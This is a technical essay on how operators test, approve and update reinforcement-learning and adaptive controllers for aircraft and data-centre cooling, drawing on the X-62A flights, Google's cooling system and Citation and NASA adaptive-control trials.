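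The officials also withheld who won, citing classification and national security. Outsiders can compare the dates, aircraft and broad order of tests across several official accounts, but they cannot independently check the closest distance or calculate how often the software approached a limit. By contrast, Singletary and colleagues published graphs of the Guardrails flights that include the small violations of the g-limit. DARPA could probably publish the number of trips and stopped fights without revealing anyone's tactics.

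Even basic details of a later X-62A flight, which carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall in May 2024, are hard to reconstruct. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reports that the aircraft pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* describes a response to a simulated threat. Both accounts may be true of different parts of the flight, but those parts would be different tests, since only a real aircraft creates a risk of collision.

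In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an Air Force test pilot pointed out other gaps. The X-62A had not yet used real combat sensors, faced uncooperative opponents or flown missions beyond air-to-air combat. The preparation had also fixed in advance what the controllers observed, which commands they could give and how they trained. The author had reason to stress these gaps because the paper introduces a training environment intended to fill them, but tests with a fixed set-up do leave other set-ups unexamined.

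### Missile evasion in 2025

Have Remy, a project of the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin, tested whether a controller trained in simple, varied simulations could evade missiles in a real aircraft. The magazine Aerospace America interviewed two of the Air Force participants. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of controllers, and the best progressed through three increasingly realistic levels of simulation. At the highest level, students sat in a simulated cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in flight.

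At least five controllers reached the live tests, which took about six flights in the autumn of 2025. The crew took off by hand, chose a controller and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". They took over again when the aircraft had evaded the simulated missile, when the missile had hit it, or when the controller exceeded the safety parameters. The participants did not say how often the last of these happened.

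The pilots recognised most, but not all, of the manoeuvres. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled that one controller turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, whereas a pilot would normally bank left and pull. The crew floated in their seats through a wide turn that ended in a dive, and Wang called the flight "extremely nauseating".

The episode shows why a flight can teach people something that a ground simulator cannot. Students may have watched the same manoeuvre in the simulator, but its fixed seat cannot keep them weightless. The discomfort of weightlessness matters if it affects a safety pilot who may have to take over.

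Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points and "robust" transfer from simulation to flight. The company also says that monitoring software compared the controllers' behaviour in flight with their behaviour in simulation, and that engineers could send updates to the aircraft within hours. The manufacturer did not publish the size of the differences or any threshold for stopping a test because of them.

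The participants told Aerospace America that they were testing whether the training method worked in real flight, not whether the controllers evaded every missile, and that the method did work. This aim was sensible because some of the missiles were impossible to evade, but it means the more than 100 completed test points can't be counted as that many successful evasions. The Aviationist says it is unclear whether the team repeatedly retrained the controllers between flights or went through the steps once. If it retrained them between flights, some of the test points apply only to earlier versions of the controllers.

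### A real sensor and a real target in 2026

In April 2026 the X-62A intercepted a real T-38 jet in a test programme called HAVE HEAT. A pod under the aircraft tracked the target's heat and passed the measurements to the controller. Such tests usually simulate sensor signals so that engineers can isolate one problem at a time, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. Real sensor data are noisy and incomplete, so this step filled one of the gaps that the test pilot had identified the year before.

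Lockheed Martin claims 27 successful intercepts over eight flights. It does not give the number of attempts, the closest distance or the number of trips, or say whether the T-38 tried to escape. If there were only 27 attempts, all independent and under identical conditions, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10.5 percent. If there were more, some failed and the bound would be higher.

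That month, the Air Force also tested safety rules in a separate programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, which installed a controller from an outside developer. According to Kohler, these "enhanced safety rules" were meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking operational limits set by its users. Kohler does not list the limits or report how often the rules intervened. Kohler also does not say whether the rules were active during the 27 intercepts, so the intercepts should not be counted as tests of them.

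It is also unclear who approved each controller. For the dogfights, Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said the team moved to live flight only after simulations showed the software was routinely safe. In Have Remy, the crew chose which approved controller to start. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin accounts of the 2025 and 2026 tests don't identify who cleared individual controllers for flight. Valpiani also told Breaking Defense that no route existed for certifying an aircraft under machine-learned control, so approval for these tests covered only experimental flights.

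The next step is already under way in Florida, where a controller has flown a modified F-16 from the ordinary fleet. DARPA says the modification leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the agency plans to test several aircraft at once. Its announcement describes the pilot's switch but no equivalent of the X-62A's safety trips. Unless the new aircraft have similar protection, the X-62A's clean record is only partial evidence of their safety, because its controllers flew with the trips in place.

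### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Google could use an advice stage because a cooling system changes much more slowly than a jet. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built a system that recommended settings for pumps, fans and other cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to carry out each recommendation. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the system cut the energy used for cooling by around 40 percent. The figure comes from Google, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised it because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it.

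Staff learned from the recommendations, for instance that it was better to spread the work over more machines. But carrying them out took too much effort, so they asked whether the software could do so itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the system that followed. It repeats these steps every five minutes:

1. The software collects measurements from thousands of sensors.
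2. Neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards actions that would break the operators' limits, or whose effects it cannot predict with confidence, and picks the one that should use least energy.
4. The data centre's own control system checks that action against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

The separate check matters because the software runs remotely. If the software sends a bad command, the local system can still reject it. But the two checks can fail together if they rely on the same faulty thermometer.

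Staff can return control to the conventional rules at any time, and the system leaves AI control automatically if it violates a safety constraint. Both changeovers are smooth, to avoid jolting the equipment. Leaving AI control is much harder on an aircraft, which has no neutral state in which it can wait for an engineer.

Google also limited the software to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, and planned to widen it as confidence grew. Gamble and Gao report that the efficiency gain rose from 12 percent at the launch of direct control to about 30 percent nine months later. In that time the software would have made almost 80,000 decisions in a data centre that it controlled continuously. Those decisions were far from independent, but some were made in weather that a short test would have missed. In winter the software discovered a manoeuvre that surprised staff. It produced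 colder water than usual, which saved energy and stayed within the operators' limits.

Researchers disagree about whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, because a system that predicts the results of actions and picks the best one may be ordinary predictive control. There is a stronger case for calling the later trials reinforcement learning, and their developers describe the main algorithm as similar to Google's.

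### Trials with published constraints

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested that later controller on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The researchers came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building controls. One method was to alternate daily between the new controller and Trane's existing rules, so that both faced similar weather. The new controller used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

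At every step, the controller considered 100,000 possible actions and predicted the effect of each on energy use and on 24 measurements with limits. It made each prediction with several neural networks that had started training from different random weights. If the networks disagreed, it treated the prediction as uncertain. It kept an action only if

$$\mu+\alpha\sigma\le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ measures the disagreement, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ sets how cautious the controller is. For example, suppose the water must stay below 8 °C and $\alpha$ is 2. An action with a prediction of 7.4 °C and a disagreement of 0.2 °C gives 7.8 °C and passes. One with a prediction of 7.2 °C and a disagreement of 0.5 °C gives 8.2 °C and fails, although its average prediction is cooler.

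The controller usually chose the action with the best predicted energy use after a penalty for uncertainty. Occasionally it favored actions with more uncertain predictions to gather new data, but only among those that had passed the test. The building's own system then checked the chosen action and could change it. This second check was necessary because several networks can make the same wrong prediction, particularly when they have all learned from the same data.

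Luo and colleagues do not claim that this method guarantees safety. They allowed a small amount of violation and adjusted the limits by hand when the predictions were not good enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the controller kept within comfort limits about as well as the existing rules did. The networks retrained every day, so the operators were approving a procedure and its limits rather than a fixed policy.

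Two buildings are a small sample, and later evidence has grown slowly. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 report of energy savings of 14 to 21 percent in a working data centre. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, still concludes that evidence from real use lags behind the algorithms. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes stronger checks before release. It would run each candidate policy in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the particular data centre, and replace any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one.

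### How a gate becomes weaker

Each stage takes time, so a team under pressure may skip one. ACE had planned to fly its controllers on smaller aircraft before a full-sized jet. DARPA's Hefron said that going directly to the X-62A instead saved a year or more. The decision was defensible because the X-62A had proven safety trips and a pilot, and a small aircraft would have behaved differently from an F-16. But it removed a chance to see the controllers fail in real flight with nobody on board.

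Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pacini, who commanded a test squadron at Edwards, told Airman Magazine that without tests the Air Force would pass all the risk on to the pilots who use a new aircraft, but that endless testing would never deliver anything. Kohler presents the "compressed timelines" of the April 2026 programmes as an achievement. No public evidence shows that haste led anyone to fly an unsafe controller, but people who get credit for speed have a reason to interpret ambiguous results favourably.

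Choosing the best of many controllers can also reward luck, as in the earlier example of 20 inadequate policies. This could have happened in Have Remy, which selected from dozens of controllers, though testing the winners at more realistic levels would have reduced the effect.

A run of clean tests often proves less than people think. If all 21 X-62A flights had been clean, independent tests of one unchanged controller, its failure rate per flight could still have been 13 percent. But the software changed often and the tasks became harder, so the early flights are weak evidence about the safety of the nose-to-nose passes. Clean results can also tempt an operator to remove the filter or supervisor that produced them.

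An operator can resist these pressures by fixing the requirement before the tests begin. If it wants 95 percent confidence that a safety trip will fire on fewer than 5 percent of flights, it needs 59 flights without a trip, or 93 flights with only one trip. If a trip fires on flight 40, a team with a deadline may be tempted to blame a faulty sensor, exclude that flight and stop after flight 60. Someone not responsible for the deadline should decide whether the trip counts.

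## Approving changes to a controller already in service

An operator approves a policy based on evidence about the commands it issues. Retraining changes the weights that produce those commands, so an update that fixes one fault can also change the controller's behaviour in unrelated conditions. Before installing the update, the operator has to work out how much of the old evidence still applies.

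### How a repair spreads

Imagine a policy with a single weight, $k$, which sets the upward acceleration $u$ from the descent rate $v$:

$$u = kv$$

With $k = 0.25$ per second, the policy commands 5 m/s² at a descent rate of 20 m/s, 12.5 m/s² at 50 m/s and 15 m/s² at 60 m/s. Engineers have proved that it commands at least 12 m/s² between 50 and 60 m/s. The crew complains that the pull-up at 20 m/s is too abrupt, so the engineers retrain the policy until it commands only 3 m/s² there. This lowers $k$ to 0.15 per second. The command at 60 m/s drops to 9 m/s², so the proved property no longer holds, even though the crew had complained only about the pull-up at 20 m/s.

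A network with thousands of weights can change its commands in one region of states with less effect elsewhere than a network with only a few. But each weight still influences the commands in many states, and training corrects only the states it visits. In Pong, for example, the policy that Saunders and colleagues trained with penalties alone repeatedly lost its ability to avoid the forbidden zone.

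Average test results can hide this kind of damage, as in the following hypothetical update.

| Condition | Share of flights | Violations per 10,000 flights, old policy | Violations per 10,000 flights, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm air | 90% | 20 | 5 |
| Gusts | 9% | 50 | 40 |
| Steep dives | 1% | 10 | 300 |
| All flights | 100% | 22.6 | 11.1 |

The update halves the average violation rate but makes steep dives 30 times as likely to break a limit. A test of 1,000 typical flights would include about ten steep dives, with a 74 percent chance that none would break a limit. With 100 steep dives, that chance drops to about 5 percent. An operator should therefore set a separate requirement for each condition and test the rare ones far more often than they occur in service.

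The operator could also keep the old policy for steep dives and use the new one elsewhere. The switch between them would then need its own tests.

### Versions, bounded adaptation and free learning

A frozen policy changes only when the operator installs a new version, so each approval covers one set of weights. Engineers can test the exact version that will fly.

Under bounded adaptation, the controller adjusts itself in service within limits that the operator has fixed. The operator approves those limits and the rule for making adjustments. The evidence has to cover every adjustment that the limits permit, so testing the controller only in its starting condition is not enough.

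A controller that learns freely in service has no such limits on how it may change, so the operator can approve only the learning procedure and any fixed protection around it. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested came close to this arrangement, retraining every day behind a separate check. People have much less time to notice that learning has gone wrong in an aircraft than in a cooling system.

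### A gate for each update

For a frozen policy, an operator can put each new version through six steps:

1. **Record what changed.** Engineers store the new weights and list every difference in the reward, training data, simulator, sensors and flight computer. Even a new graphics processor can alter the commands slightly.
2. **Rerun old failures.** The new policy faces every recorded violation, safety trip and takeover again. Engineers also vary the details slightly, so that the policy cannot pass by handling only the exact case that it trained on.
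3. **Compare the two policies' commands.** Engineers calculate the difference between the commands across the whole safe envelope and look for the largest changes.
4. **Repeat the affected proofs and tests.** These include any proof about the old weights, but engineers can keep the evidence about parts that have not changed, such as the run-time filter.
5. **Release the update to a few machines.** The operator compares their results with those of machines that still use the old version.
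6. **Keep a way back.** The operator stores the old policy with the software and settings it needs, and rehearses its return.

For the third step, the difference in a state $x$ is

$$D(x)=\lVert \pi_{\text{new}}(x)-\pi_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert$$

In the single-weight example, $D$ is 2 m/s² at the descent rate the engineers meant to change and 6 m/s² at 60 m/s. From this comparison, the engineers would know to examine fast descents before any flight. The comparison can't replace simulated flights, in which the new policy may reach states the old one never did.

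The fifth step limits the damage from a fault but may not reveal it. Suppose an operator updates five aircraft out of 100, and each flies 200 times without an accident. After these 1,000 flights, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the accident rate is below 0.3 percent. If the update causes one accident in 10,000 flights, the trial had only about a 10 percent chance of exposing the fault. If all 100 aircraft had received the update, the operator could have expected two accidents at that rate over the same period.

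An old policy may not work with a new sensor, and switching back to it in mid-manoeuvre could be dangerous. It is usually safer to let the backup controller or the pilot finish the flight and restore the old version on the ground. If the update was meant to repair a dangerous fault, restoring the old version would also be unsafe, and the operator may have to restrict or ground the machine.

### The X-62A's updates within a day

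Breaking Defense reports that engineers in DARPA's dogfighting programme sometimes changed the flight-control software within a day while building safety algorithms into the controllers. In the later missile-evasion tests, Lockheed Martin engineers recreated the controllers' real behaviour in simulation, then developed, debugged and tested updates in hours. The company writes that it was confident the updates would perform as expected when it sent them to the aircraft.

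Recreating a flight in simulation is a good way to start an update. If the simulator reproduces the fault, engineers can check that the new policy removes it. But neither account lists what the teams rechecked for each update. Passing only the scenario that prompted the change would be much weaker evidence than also passing every earlier test.

An update that flies the next day can have thorough simulated evidence but almost no flight evidence of its own. A team that runs 100 simulations in parallel at normal speed can complete 10,000 two-minute flights in under three and a half hours, and a verifier could work through all the ACAS Xu claims from the 2026 competition in at most six hours. At the X-62A's pace in December 2022, however, the 59 flights without a safety trip from the earlier example would take about 11 weeks.

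The Air Current reports that the X-62A's safety trips stayed the same when the aircraft received its upgrade for machine learning in 2022. Chief test pilot Bill Gray called that decision "hugely important". Evidence about the trips carried over from one policy to the next, so the team did not have to rely entirely on the newest software. An operator that changes the policy and its protection in the same update loses this advantage. The trips also do not cover every hazard, so an update that changes how the aircraft approaches a hazard outside their coverage needs additional checks.

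### Learning aboard a Cessna Citation

Engineers from the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology let a controller learn while it flew a crewed business jet, a Cessna Citation II, in November 2022 and August 2023. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) describe the tests in *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* and believe these were the first flights of an online reinforcement-learning controller on an aircraft in the European certification class for large aeroplanes.

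The controller started each trial with no knowledge of the aircraft. Instead of a neural network, it used a simple model of how the aircraft responds to small control movements:

$$\Delta x_{t+1}\approx F\,\Delta x_t+G\,\Delta\delta_t$$

Here $\Delta x_t$ is the latest change in the aircraft's motion, and $\Delta\delta_t$ is the change in the control surfaces. $F$ describes how the motion continues by itself, and $G$ describes the effect of the controls. The controller updated both 1,000 times a second. It used a third set of numbers, $P$, to estimate the future penalty from the current state, with higher penalties for large tracking errors and control movements. It then chose the control movement with the lowest estimated penalty.

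Only $F$, $G$ and $P$ could adapt. The engineers fixed the form of the equations and the settings of the learning algorithm beforehand, and they reset the learned numbers after every trial. The controller flew one axis at a time, either pitch or roll, while the control surfaces for the other axis stayed in position. A computer generated the target rates, such as a gentle roll to one side and back. The cost formula included neither altitude nor airspeed, so the controller could not keep the aircraft inside a written envelope by itself. Instead, the team agreed the airspace with the pilots and chose targets that would keep the aircraft within it.

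*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes the clearance process. Engineers first tested the controller in simulation and used a search algorithm to find the combination of modelling errors that harmed it most. They had planned to connect the flight software to a real-time simulation of the aircraft, but no compatible simulation model was available, so they checked the software on the parked aircraft instead. They then tested the model learning in flight before they let the controller use the learned model.

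During the flights, the crew used one laptop to engage, disengage or reset the controller. A second laptop showed how well the learned model predicted the aircraft's motion, so that the crew could intervene if the predictions got worse. The pilots set the flaps and landing gear, and steadied the aircraft before each trial. The published accounts describe how the crew could disengage the controller from the laptop, but not how a pilot would take over in an emergency.

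### What went wrong and what worked

The researchers list 36 trials, including further flights in December 2023, and seven of the 36 did not meet their specifications. In two of the first five trials, the controller learned the wrong sign for the effect of the elevator, the surface on the tail that controls pitch. The aircraft then entered what the researchers call an off-nominal flight condition.

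A wrong sign is dangerous because each correction increases the error. In a simplified example, one unit of elevator movement lowers the pitch rate by two units, but the controller has learned that it raises the rate by two. To raise the rate by one unit, the controller moves the elevator by half a unit. The rate drops by one instead, so the error grows from one to two. The next correction doubles it to four.

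In both trials, the controller had learned its model in about 20 seconds and then frozen it before learning how to fly. Nobody had checked the frozen numbers, so freezing them did not make the controller safer. Five of the ten trials with this sequential method failed. The team then let all parts of the controller keep learning throughout each trial, and the remaining 11 trials in August 2023 met their specifications. Continuous learning could correct early mistakes, which probably explains some of the improvement. But the engineers had also changed the test movements and the length of the learning phases by then, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of continuous learning.

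Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) report in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft* that the controller adapted to changes in the aircraft. Its learned cost estimate differed most from the estimate for normal flight when the flaps were at 40 degrees, but the controller still followed its targets, with slight oscillations. In these trials, the pilots had set the flaps before the learning began.

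The December trials were harder because the pilots changed the aircraft's configuration while the controller was flying it. Of all the trials, these most resembled a fault in mid-flight, which is the main reason for wanting such a controller. The controller worked when the pilots lowered and raised the landing gear, and in all three trials with the flaps at 15 degrees. It failed in both trials with the flaps extended to 40 degrees, the largest change. The team did not test an engine failure or complete its planned checks of flight in turbulence.

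### NASA's Learn-to-Fly tests

NASA's Learn-to-Fly project also had a controller adjust itself in flight, but it used adaptive control instead of reinforcement learning. In adaptive control, engineers write the rule for adjusting the controller, and no reward shapes its behaviour. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2021) describes flights of a small uncrewed aeroplane, the E1. The aeroplane's software improved a model of the aerodynamics five times a second and recalculated the controller's settings from it. A faster adaptive part compared the aircraft's response with the model's prediction and corrected for the difference.

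A remote pilot handled take-off and landing and could take direct control at any time. For the hardest tests, engineers added a hidden feedback loop that moved the left elevator and made the aeroplane unstable in pitch. The learning software had no measurement of that elevator and started with a model of a stable aircraft. After some large pitch swings, the software was flying the aeroplane smoothly within a few seconds. The pilot could barely control it in this unstable state, even when moving the stick almost to its limits.

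The result is impressive, but the crew could end the danger by switching off the loop, which a pilot with a broken elevator cannot do. The researchers also considered it too risky to fly the unstable aeroplane without the adaptive part, so the flights don't show how much that part contributed.

Snyder and colleagues' mathematical guarantee did not cover the flights either. To prove that the intended response would remain stable, they had to assume at least 2.15 seconds between changes to the model, but the software changed it every 0.2 seconds. They point out that this condition may be stricter than necessary and that the model settled soon after learning began. Both points are reasonable, but an operator who needed a proof would still have to slow the updates or find a proof that allows more frequent ones.

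In both Learn-to-Fly and the Citation tests, learning conflicted with steady flight. A controller learns how the aircraft responds only if the controls move, so both teams added small, deliberate control movements. In simulation, the NASA team found that a controller that suppressed disturbances too well made the aircraft's behaviour harder to identify.

### What aviation regulators had accepted

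By June 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive flight controller for use in national airspace, according to Konatala and colleagues. They cite earlier work on the obstacles, which include unclear specifications, the difficulty of proving stability, and a lack of good tools for monitoring what a controller learns. Modern tools can generate flight code that complies with aviation software standards, but those standards help to show that the code carries out the design correctly, not that the controller will learn safe behaviour.

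In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works with them. Konatala and colleagues note that it excludes more autonomous systems, such as their own. By their account, the guidance's scope depends on how much authority a system has as well as on whether it keeps learning. Freezing a policy would prevent unapproved changes in flight, but a frozen policy that flew the aircraft by itself could still fall outside the guidance.

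In April 2024, Colonel James Valpiani said that no certification path existed for aircraft under machine-learned control. The later X-62A flights were experimental, so they don't show whether that has changed. The FAA or EASA may have changed its rules since the first half of 2024, so an operator planning to certify a controller at the end of 2026 would need to check both regulators' current documents, separately for frozen and online-learning systems.

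### Should an operator allow bounded adaptation?

Adaptation is attractive because a fault can make an approved policy wrong within seconds, long before anyone can test a new version. Suppose damage reduces the effect of an aircraft's controls to 60 percent of normal. A fixed controller that commands an upward acceleration of 15 m/s² would then produce only 9 m/s². An adaptive component could detect the shortfall and add 10 m/s² to the command, which would restore the 15 m/s² if the control surfaces could still move far enough.

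The difficulty is choosing the limit, because one that lets the adaptive part make large helpful corrections also lets it make large harmful ones, for example after a sensor error. The table gives the height needed to stop a 60 m/s descent, ignoring delay.

| Largest correction allowed | Damaged aircraft, best correction | Healthy aircraft, worst correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 m | 120 m |
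| 3 m/s² | 167 m | 150 m |
| 10 m/s² | 120 m | 360 m |

A tight limit on corrections keeps mistakes small but gives little help after serious damage. An operator can loosen the limit by adding a filter that checks the combined command and allows a large correction only if the result is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control* takes this approach with a learning controller on a simulated Citation jet and reports fewer failures with a safety layer than without one.

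A filter can confuse the adaptive part, however. If the filter weakens a command, the aircraft responds less than expected, and the adaptive part may treat this as damage and push harder. Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, propose a remedy for a simulated aircraft. They keep a conventional controller and train an adaptive part by reinforcement learning to correct its errors. In simplified form, the actual tracking error $e$ and the expected error $e_m$ change as follows:

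$$\dot e=-Ke+a+\Delta-f,\qquad \dot e_m=-Ke_m-f$$

$K$ sets how quickly the conventional controller removes errors, $a$ is the learned correction, $\Delta$ is the effect of damage or modelling errors, and $f$ is the effect of the filter's change. Because $f$ appears in both equations, it cancels when the adaptive part compares the two errors:

$$\dot e-\dot e_m=-K(e-e_m)+a+\Delta$$

The adaptive part therefore responds to the damage without changing the filter's decision. The filter still needs a good enough model of the damaged aircraft. Raguse and colleagues estimate the modelling error in flight, but their method assumes that the error and its rate of change stay within known bounds, which might not hold after severe damage.

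Another objection is that past flights provide weaker evidence about an adaptive controller than about a frozen policy. A thousand clean flights of a frozen policy all test the same weights, whereas an adaptive controller may use different settings on each flight. Even 1,000 flights of a healthy aircraft also reveal little about how the controller adapts to a broken one. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* recounts that NASA's adaptive networks of 2006 to 2008 had trouble in such cases. The operator would need to deliberately test many kinds of fault, including false ones caused by bad sensors.

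On present evidence, frozen versions are the better choice for normal service, and free learning in flight is hard to justify. Bounded adaptation makes most sense in an emergency controller that stays off until a fault has made the approved one unreliable. Konatala and colleagues also suggest that their controller could complement a conventional one in an emergency. The version they tested is not ready for that role, because in each trial it made test movements for at least 20 seconds before taking control. An aircraft descending at 60 m/s would lose 1,200 m in 20 seconds.
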